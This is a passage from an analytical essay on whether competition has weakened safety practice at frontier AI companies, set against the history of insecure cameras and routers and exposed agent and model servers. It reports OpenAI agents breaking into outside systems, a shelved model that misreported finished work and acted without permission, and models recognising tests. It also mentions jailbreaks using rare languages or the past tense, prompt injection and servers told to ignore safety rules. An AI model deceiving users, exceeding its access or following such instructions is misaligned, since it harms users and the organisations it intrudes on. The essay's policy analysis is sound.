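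Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades and treat arms races as one of the risks of a normal technology. If they are right, no single release is likely to bring a decisive lead, and AI competition is more like competition among ordinary products. Models of a race for one huge prize would then be less useful, and the history of cameras and routers would be a better guide.

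## Whether competition has weakened safety practice at AI companies

The models differ on whether close rivals will cut safety work or hold back together. AI companies have now competed for several years, and some of what they did is on record. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety rules and revised them several times. A revision shows that competition weakened safety only if the company now does or promises less than before and rivals were the reason. Most well-known cases meet one of these conditions more clearly than the other.

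### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check some new models for dangerous abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4, released two years earlier, said testers had six months for that model and found some dangerous abilities only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. The Decoder, a technology news site, also mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

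OpenAI gave efficiency as its reason in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days later. The company said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, while experts continued to do slower "deep dives". The explanation does not mention competition, but a company without rivals would have less reason to release models so often.

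Testing time per model can exaggerate a decline in safety testing. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of tests, and now releases six, each after three weeks. The time per model has fallen by 88%, but the yearly total has fallen by 31%, from 26 weeks to 18. If each model differs little from the last, many of the earlier results still apply. However, testers who have three weeks will miss a problem that takes two months to find.

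Less frequent testing isn't always worse. In October 2024 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, began requiring a new full assessment after six months' worth of further model improvement instead of three. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The new rule is formally weaker, but it may have produced better tests.

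OpenAI's shorter safety tests are the best candidate for a decline in a company's practice rather than its promises. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't compare OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 with those it ran two years later.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The line Fortune quoted, that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements after a rival's release, summarises a longer passage in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If another developer releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards, the passage allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

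OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's release can limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by refusing to give the same help. This would be true even if OpenAI were not at risk of losing customers.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would let OpenAI drop to 4, so the least careful developer determines how far the others may weaken their safeguards. The condition about overall risk could prevent most of that drop. If OpenAI had ten times as many users as the rival, weakening its safeguards would give many more people access to the dangerous ability.

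Under a less noticed passage of OpenAI's framework that may matter as much, the company's internal safety group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI must give public notice and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's only when it lowers its requirements, not when the group makes this routine judgement. A careless rival could therefore influence a release without OpenAI announcing it.

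Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. The first version of Anthropic's rules, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, required only that another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

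OpenAI's statements from August and September 2026 describe stricter requirements, not a use of its clause.

In the April 2025 update, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, a more immediate change that it did not publicly link to rivals. Fortune reported criticism that a mandatory test for disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The narrower framework may have made releases easier, but OpenAI could also have wanted to concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber threats.

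### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with two lists, one of measures it will take whatever other companies do, and one of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

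Anthropic gave competition as a central reason. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Neither statement names a particular rival.

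The policy also states that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face that choice later, not because a competitor had overtaken it during a pause. A race can therefore weaken a company's rules before the company has lost ground to a rival by being careful.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

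That last reason explains the change only if there is also competition, or at least some other disadvantage to waiting. A company that cannot yet build a safeguard can keep its promise by pausing until it can. Giving up the promise makes sense only if the disadvantages of pausing are too great, and Anthropic argues that rivals would make them so. A company with no rivals would still lose revenue during a pause, but it could resume in the same position.

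Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use. They worried less than other critics about the loss of its promise to pause, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because the earlier clause about competitors had made the promise conditional. They also note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

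The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else or every competitor at the frontier can show that its own models are safe. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each side is careful if it trusts the other to be careful. The policy makes no such commitment for the case that worries people most, in which rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is much weaker than a promise.

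An earlier, smaller change at Anthropic is in some ways more revealing. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It began applying the standard to new models that same month. Anthropic did not mention rivals when it explained the change. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into giving it.

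The reasoning may be sound, but the timing suggests that Anthropic could have been fitting the rule to the security it had ready. If its defences could not stop a sophisticated insider, the old rule would have blocked the models' release, which the new rule allowed, and the change would fully count as an erosion of safety practice. It is not publicly known whether the defences fell short of the old rule.

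### Late reports at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, another name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it had already tested the model for safety and that the March release was experimental. It had published a technical report with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, so the delay was a step back from its earlier practice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card and published one on 20 August.

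When a company publishes its test report weeks after releasing a model, customers and researchers use the model in the meantime without knowing what the company found. If the report contains a serious warning, most of the people it might have helped are already using the model. The company may still have run the tests on time.

Competition plausibly contributed to the delays, since Google and xAI were both trying to catch up with OpenAI and publishing a report doesn't bring in users the way a launch does. But neither delay saved much time before release. Google could presumably have finished a short document by March if someone senior had insisted, so low priority explains its delay at least as well as a shortage of time. xAI's missing report looks more like neglect, as the company was young and had published its safety framework only as a draft.

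### Security work that OpenAI had not finished

The closest parallel to an insecure camera is an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at other organisations. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes what the company had to repair afterwards.

OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs its models write, and between its research computers and the internet. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Isolating untrusted programs and limiting access rights are old security practices, so a company training models to write and run code could have foreseen that it would need them.

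This fits the definition of security debt because OpenAI left foreseeable work undone and outsiders suffered some of the harm. OpenAI did monitor the work it considered most dangerous, but it left other work for later. Unlike a camera maker, it could also repair its systems quickly because they were its own.

A company might postpone such repairs because they use computing power it could use elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips, monitoring it takes about 200 more, which could have run other experiments. A race makes those 200 chips more valuable, but a company without rivals would also save money by skipping the monitoring. OpenAI did not blame rivals for the gap.

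### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, first reported the news for the Wall Street Journal and described it as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

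Like the pause in August, this is not what a simple race account predicts. One possible explanation is that competition encouraged caution here. Customers will eventually notice if an assistant claims to have finished a report it never started, or deletes files nobody asked it to touch, and they can switch to Anthropic or Google. They can therefore judge an assistant's honesty more easily than a camera's security. Safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a weapon are different, because most of the weapon's victims would not be customers. The shelved model is better evidence about honesty towards users than about these safeguards.

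Political pressure may also have contributed. Beaumont (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But OpenAI did not fully choose the timing, since it spoke after the Wall Street Journal had published its story. According to TechSpot, the slowdown in August came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, but it gave safety as its reason.

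OpenAI probably lost little by shelving the model. It could keep selling the previous one, and customers waited only a month or two longer for an improvement, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It lost more from the August slowdown, when it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

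OpenAI did all this while believing that it would lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later company post, reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI was therefore under pressure to deploy, but something else outweighed that pressure, most likely the break-ins, which gave it a clearer idea of how much an accident could harm it. In the two-developer game, a developer that revises its own expected loss from 100 to 300 will run the tests if it trusts its rival to run them too.

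It also helped that others in the industry were talking about slowing down. Beaumont describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as one of several leaders calling for a slowdown. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on shared standards and to support international rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved its model, proposed requiring developers to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Such rules would appeal both to a company that fears losing ground by being careful alone and to a large company that can afford the paperwork more easily than its smaller rivals. The statements do not show which motive mattered more.

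### Why safety frameworks spread

AI companies have adopted more safety rules since 2023, which one would not expect if competition only weakened safety. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped to start this kind of competition, which it calls a "race to the top."

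Imitation is one reason AI companies have published safety frameworks, but governments were also involved. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require parts of them. It is hard to tell how many companies would have written one simply because a competitor had.

The frameworks have had some practical effect. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anthropic credits its framework with pushing it to build filters that block such help. It also says it could add these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

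That may be why the rule survived. Anthropic kept and improved the safeguards it could manage, and withdrew its promise about later ones that might have forced it to stop. The same company can therefore provide evidence for both sides, which a count of frameworks misses because it includes both easy and difficult promises. Imitation can also weaken safety practice. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's rules will now copy their loosening without the extra reports that Anthropic introduced to make up for it.

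### What experts and graders have concluded

Bengio and colleagues write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that delaying a model for more tests could lose a company market share. They found only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work. Few companies report incidents, outsiders cannot see how consistently a company follows its own rules, and there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

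It is harder to measure whether safety practice has weakened because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. A company could spend as much time on testing as it did in 2023 and learn less from it, so a decline in the quality of its safety tests would not prove that it had reduced its effort.

Experts consider competition one of the most serious risks from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. If companies and governments carried on as they were, competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics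 a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Under a second scenario with practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and competition was not among them. The experts apparently thought these measures could make a race less dangerous. But the figures are opinions about the future, not observations of what companies had done. The question also covered competition between countries, and its definition of the risk already assumed that a race makes unsafe releases more likely.

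The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has a panel grade AI companies on safety. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while five other companies received grades of D or D−. A year earlier the best grade was a C. These grades hardly suggest that safety practice has collapsed, but the small improvement means little because the institute changed its questions and some of its graders between editions. Low grades could also mean that companies neglected safety from the start or put off safety work, rather than that their practices weakened.

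Companies facing much the same competition also received very different grades. Meta and xAI compete with OpenAI and Google for users and researchers, yet scored much lower. Competition may push all of them to rush, but it does not explain why some resist that pressure better than others. There was a similarly wide gap between camera makers in the European consumer tests, where some kept high scores for years in a crowded market.

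### How much of this is erosion

The table sorts the changes by kind and compares the companies' explanations with other possible causes.

| Change | Kind of failure | Did the company's explanation mention rivals? | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Possible erosion of practice | No, but anonymous sources did | Automated tests and smaller, more frequent updates |
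| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | Permission for later erosion | Yes | Safeguards prevent less harm if a rival has none |
| Persuasion dropped from OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Erosion of a rule | No | A decision to concentrate on other dangers |
| Narrower security standard at Anthropic, May 2025 | Erosion of a rule | No | A better understanding of who might steal a model |
| Late model cards at Google and xAI, 2025 | Debt, and possibly erosion at Google and neglect at xAI | Not in Google's case | Low priority for reports |
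| Anthropic's promise to pause, withdrawn February 2026 | Erosion of a commitment | Yes | Safeguards that no company could yet build |
| Gaps in OpenAI's security and monitoring, until August 2026 | Debt | No | Cost, and a poor estimate of the danger |

Anthropic replaced a written commitment it had in 2025 with a weaker one in 2026, and gave competition as a reason. That is an erosion of safety practice. A camera's missing update system is not, because the maker had no such system to give up. None of the device makers' records is such direct evidence that competition weakened an existing practice.

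The commitment that eroded, however, was a promise about the future. No public case shows a company lowering a safeguard because of a rival and then releasing a model that its earlier rules would have stopped. Anthropic's narrower security standard comes closest to allowing such a release, but that case doesn't involve a rival. If the anonymous sources are right, OpenAI's shorter tests may show actual practice getting worse under competition.

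The companies' explanations are weak evidence for or against an effect of competition. A company that cuts tests to beat a rival has good reason to say it did so for efficiency. A company that drops a promise because it is inconvenient can blame careless competitors, which sounds better than the real reason. Anthropic's explanation deserves some weight because the company admitted that no rival had yet forced it to make the change, which weakens its own case for making it.

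Together, the cases suggest that competition has weakened companies' safety promises and probably shortened some tests, while incidents, customers and governments have pushed companies to be more careful. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that these pressures can outweigh competition, at least for a few weeks or months and after something has already gone wrong.

The record also makes the more open companies look worse than they may be. Anyone can compare two documents and see how Anthropic weakened its safety rules, because Anthropic published both and kept a list of the changes. The same comparison is impossible for a developer that has never published any safety rules, just as no one can check whether a camera maker kept to a support period it never stated.

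## Which conditions of the device market hold for frontier AI

The third premise is that frontier AI shares the conditions that let competition weaken device security. Some similarities between the two markets matter much more to this premise than others. The fact that camera makers and AI developers both sell software under pressure from rivals proves little by itself.

### What has to match

A cause will have the same effect in a new case only if the conditions it depends on are also present there. Road salt rusts a car because salty water reaches steel. A carbon-fibre bicycle frame on the same road gets just as wet but doesn't rust, because it contains no steel.

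Competition probably weakened device security mainly by pushing prices down. This could happen because buyers didn't see or value security, most victims were not customers, margins were thin, and makers earned little after the sale. If frontier AI lacks one of these conditions, competition may still make it less safe, but it would have to do so in some other way, for which the history of cameras is no evidence.

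The table compares cheap devices with frontier models that run on their developer's computers and with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Condition | Cheap camera or router | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers judge safety? | Rarely | Only the faults they meet in use | Experts can test it, but most users can't |
| Who bears the loss? | Mostly strangers | Customers, strangers and sometimes the developer | Users and strangers |
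| How many sellers? | Hundreds, and entry is cheap | A few, and entry is very expensive | More than at the frontier |
| Money and skill for safety work | Often little | A lot | Varies widely |
| Who controls updates? | Often the owner, or nobody | The developer | Whoever has a copy |
| Length of use | Years | Often months | No limit |
| Do failures spread together? | Across devices with the same software | Across everything that uses the model | Across copies and modified versions |
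| Can the developer undo a release? | Rarely | Yes, but not the harm already done | No |
| Do engineers know the fixes? | Mostly | Only for some risks | Only for some risks |

### Buyers and victims

AI buyers have at least as much trouble judging safety as camera buyers do, and AI developers have trouble too. The seller in Akerlof's used-car market knows which cars are bad, and a camera maker can find out whether its cameras share a password by looking at two of them. AI tests are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Buyers and developers who relied on those scores would have seen little difference.

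This changes how competition can do damage. A seller who knows that a product is bad can profit by hiding it, while one who doesn't know can profit by not looking hard for problems, for instance by ending the tests before they find one that would delay the release.

Frontier AI also has external costs, because many of the people it could harm, such as victims of fake intimate images, are not customers. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to hold anyone liable, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is split among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. The chip company, factory and brand behind a camera divide responsibility in much the same way.

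However, frontier developers suffer more from their own failures than camera makers do. A camera maker loses almost nothing when its cameras are used in a botnet, while OpenAI stopped valuable work after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. A developer could also lose its business in the worst disasters, though the rest of the world could lose far more.

### Sellers, margins and skill

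The two markets differ much more in who can enter them. A new camera brand can hire a factory that already has a design. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that such costs push the market towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is expensive but each extra user costs little, so the largest company has the lowest average cost. They expected one or a few companies to lead, with intense competition among the models behind them. Several companies still compete at the frontier, so no monopoly has formed. Their argument is also a little weaker now, because newer models use more computing power per question, which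 raises the cost of each extra user.

A few large companies can afford safety work that hundreds of small ones can't. Suppose a year of thorough security work costs £1 million. A brand that sells 50,000 cameras would spend £20 per camera, as much as the insecure camera in the earlier example cost to make. An AI developer with 50 million paying users would spend 2p per user. In Jo's model of software markets, if all buyers respond to security, companies choose a level of security about eight times as high in a market of five companies as in a market of 394.

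Vipra and Korinek also think concentration may encourage producers to take more account of safety risks, since competition might push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. But they consider the advantage of being first to be large, provided a company keeps spending heavily on its product and marketing. The pressure to deploy could therefore be stronger on AI developers than on camera makers, even though AI developers can afford much more safety work.

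Ignorance is a poor explanation for missing precautions at frontier AI developers. A company that makes connected kettles may have nobody who understands firmware, but the leading AI companies employ safety and security specialists. If they leave out an ordinary precaution, they have probably given it too low a priority.

Open-weight models could still bring price competition to the frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of them are less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. A developer can charge a high price for something only its newest model can do, but perhaps not for long. This gives it a reason to release the next model quickly, whereas the camera maker mostly responded to cheap rivals by cutting costs.

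### The fixes that nobody has yet

The largest difference from frontier AI is that engineers knew how to fix the devices. In 2015 a competent engineer could have listed most of what a camera needed to be secure: a separate password for each unit, a way to install updates, an address for reporting flaws, and standard hardening settings. None of this required research, and anyone could check whether the company had done it.

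No such list would make an advanced AI model safe. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can't yet reliably train a model to behave as they intend, partly because their intention is hard to describe. For example, a developer who wants accurate and helpful answers may train the model to predict the next word in a text, but these goals only partly overlap. Further training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it may not refuse every form of a request. Researchers have got past refusals by writing the request in a language that was rare in the training data, or just by putting it in the past tense.

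A developer can train the model to refuse past-tense requests too, but can't show that the next rewording will fail. Ordinary software also has undiscovered flaws, but once someone finds one, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and test that the correction works. A model has no such lines to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often can't trace how a particular input led to a particular answer.

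Two lines of research might eventually give stronger assurances. In one, researchers examine a model's internal calculations for signs of danger, but the methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In the other, researchers try to prove mathematically that a model meets certain safety requirements. Such proofs assume that the model faces the same conditions in use as in testing, and they don't yet work for large models.

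Other safeguards reduce a risk without removing it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Developers report that these attacks succeed less often against newer models, but Bengio and colleagues still considered the success rate relatively high when an attacker had ten attempts. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.4.

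### Why "debt" is often the wrong word

A device maker can measure its security debt and clear it by doing the work it put off. Suppose a camera company needs two weeks to give each unit its own password, six to finish the updater and one to set up a page for reporting flaws. If each week of delay costs £100,000 in lost sales, the nine weeks of work will cost £900,000 plus wages. The company knows this cost even if it decides not to do the work.

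An AI developer that wants to be sure its model will never deceive its users can't make this calculation. A nine-week delay might uncover some problems and reduce others, but no known amount of work would give the developer that certainty. When nobody knows what work would remove a danger, a company that releases the model anyway is taking a gamble rather than putting off work it knows how to do.

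The distinction matters because deployment pressure affects the two decisions differently. The camera company loses nine weeks to its rivals by being careful. Suppose the AI developer thinks a reliable method is equally likely to take one year or five. Its expected wait is three years, and it might not recognise the method even once it had been found. Few companies would wait that long while a rival kept going. Competition can therefore make an unsolved problem more dangerous than a neglected one, but the device makers' record offers little evidence about this because they rarely had to decide whether to wait for a solution.

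Other AI risks are debt, such as the security work that OpenAI had left unfinished before its agents broke into other systems. Another example would be skipping sandboxing, the well-known precaution of restricting what an agent can reach, such as the internet or the files on a computer. Sandboxing makes an agent somewhat less useful, since an agent without internet access can't book a flight, for example.

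Describing all AI risk as debt suggests that a company could become safe by taking the precautions it has put off, so a developer that had taken every known precaution might look safer than it was. But treating every risk as an unsolved problem would excuse companies that skip precautions they already know how to take.

### A hosted model that its developer can change overnight

Hosted models are the least like cameras. If a developer discovers that its model will explain how to attack a water company, it can add a filter the next day, and every customer gets it without doing anything. The developer can also watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible.

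Products that depend on their owners for updates improve much more slowly. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reported that owners of exposed Cleo business file-transfer servers typically upgraded 1.9% of them a month. At that rate, 79% of the servers would still run the old version after a year. Owners upgrade faster when they fear an attack. After the US government listed two critical Cleo flaws as under attack and a criminal gang said it had carried out attacks, 63% of the servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version by January 2025.

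Control over updates is valuable only if the developer knows what to change. The developer can block a harmful request it has seen, but may miss an unfamiliar version of the same request. An update also can't take back answers people have already received, such as help planning an attack.

A small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and other fields, so an overnight change to one model may also disrupt thousands of products. A flaw in one model can spread to those products too. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A hospital that keeps a second supplier's model as a backup may therefore be less protected than it thinks.

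Easy updates may encourage early release, as in the model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, where a company with many users gains from selling first and patching later. This policy is fairly harmless when a fault only annoys customers for a week, but it is a bad one when a fault could cause a disaster on the first day.

Some of the danger from AI also arises before any customer has the model. The leading companies use more capable models internally than those they sell, and OpenAI's own agents broke into other organisations' systems. The camera maker faces only a tiny corresponding risk, because a camera in the laboratory does not attack anyone unless an outsider takes it over.

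### An open-weight model that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is harder to fix than a camera. Websites that host the model can remove it, which stops many casual users from finding it, but the developer can't delete the copies people already have. The developer can release a safer version, as a camera maker can release new firmware. But while the owner of a hijacked camera would normally prefer a secure one, someone who wants help with a cyberattack prefers the unsafe model, so the people the developer most needs to reach are the least likely to install the safer version.

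Such a person can also train the model further, which can undo its earlier safety training. The developer cannot monitor this on another person's computer. SentinelOne, a security company, and Censys found 201 internet-connected computers running standard instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes this as a minimum, because the researchers could see only the instructions that the computers revealed.

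Developers often judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for one release but can miss how the risk builds up over several. If five releases in a row each add 10% to the danger, the total rises by 61%. Competing developers could all pass this test while together creating a risk that none of them would have accepted at the start.

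Open models have one safety advantage over both cameras and hosted models. Independent researchers can examine the model itself and publish what they find, much as CITL did with firmware. Communities that can't afford to train a model can also adapt an open one to their own language, and users can keep private data on their own computers. For a model that isn't capable of serious harm, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control over it.

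### Agents and model servers open to the internet

The device pattern is repeating most clearly in the software people install around AI models. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, runs on a user's own computer and can act through their email, calendar and smart-home services. Users manage it through a browser-based control panel, first released on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two panels that anyone on the internet could reach. It found 21,639 on 31 January and 85,478 on 7 April. By July the number had fallen to just over 54,000, according to Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

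Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and that its instructions recommend an encrypted connection for remote access. The owners of the exposed panels had opened them to the internet themselves. Most of these panels still required a secret token, so finding one did not let an attacker in, whereas Mirai could get into cameras with only a list of factory passwords.

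Other counts in February look worse, partly because of the companies' methods. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. It judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, though these links don't prove that OpenClaw caused the breaches.

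Attackers are at least looking for AI tools. A decoy computer run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April. That is only about one and a half a day on one decoy, which is far from an outbreak like Mirai.

Many of OpenClaw's weaknesses are of an old kind. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identified 521 instances of security weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports. The largest group, at 35.3%, concerned access, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions. People choose what to complain about, so these shares may not match the weaknesses in the software itself. Engineers have known how to control access for decades, but the consequences of failing to do so are newer, because an intruder who reaches an agent may be able to use everything its owner has connected to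 it.

OpenClaw does better than the old camera makers in one respect, because people could report its flaws and did. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. A second wave of 150 arrived while the project was still patching the first 73. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, but it also suggests the software became popular long before anyone had examined it properly.

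Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, provides better evidence about change over time. It has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the official version for Docker, a system for packaging software, accepts them from anywhere when users follow the standard instructions. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost every day for a year and found 10,473 exposed Ollama servers on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 a year later.

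Xu and colleagues then tracked servers running versions that predated the fix for one of five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded at the same internet address by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even if the same flaw had both the highest upgrade rate and the highest disappearance rate, fewer than one in ten of the servers that stayed visible had upgraded. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a server that moved to a new address and then upgraded would count as having disappeared.

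This lack of patching is hard to see in the overall figures. In two months, the share of servers with versions older than the fix for a login flaw fell from 61% to 41%, but most of the improvement came from old servers going offline and newer ones taking their place. For the oldest flaw, the share rose over the year from 7.9% to 9.3%, because people kept setting up servers with a version from 2024. The camera market also improves by replacement, but a camera stays installed for years, while half of the Ollama addresses were visible on five days or fewer.

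Rapid turnover also explains why published totals vary so much. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 addresses in a year, but only about 13,000 on an average day. The daily figure better measures how many servers an attacker could reach at once.

The owner of an exposed server, like the owner of a hijacked camera, may notice little when an attacker uses it. SentinelLABS points out that the attacker can write spam or scam emails with the server while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts also advertised the ability to use tools, such as running code or contacting other services, which makes an intrusion more serious. And 48% had models in the same compressed format, so one flaw in how such models handle text could affect much of the network at once.

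These programs are part of a wider increase in exposed AI software. Censys found 44 such products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026. The most common was n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the logins for those services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76% ran one with at least one known critical flaw. Sabin cautions that this doesn't show whether attackers could exploit a particular server.

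Little of this is evidence about a race between frontier developers. Steinberger's project is free, and much of the exposure came from choices that users made after installing it. This fits the earlier finding that a popular, easily installed product that owners don't look after is enough to produce poor security, even without a race. Frontier developers are involved only indirectly, since they can retrain a model that an agent uses but can't block access to a control panel on somebody else's computer.

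### Reputation and business customers

One possible objection to the comparison is that frontier developers are well known and have demanding customers, while many camera makers had neither advantage. A bank that pays for an AI model can hire experts to test it, write security terms into the contract and switch to a competitor if the model leaks the bank's data. Askell and colleagues accept that reputation gives a company reason to invest in safety if its customers eventually learn how safe the product is.

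The objection is right about faults that customers experience, and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that was less honest with its users fits it well. But a maker's good reputation protected its devices less than one might expect. Cisco and Huawei, which also sold to businesses, were among the makers with the most devices infected by Mirai.

Business customers are not always careful either. Many of the exposed n8n servers presumably belong to companies, and roughly 77,000 of them ran versions with a critical flaw. Zakir Durumeric, chief executive of Censys, told Sabin that companies were already struggling to keep track of their software before employees started building their own AI applications.

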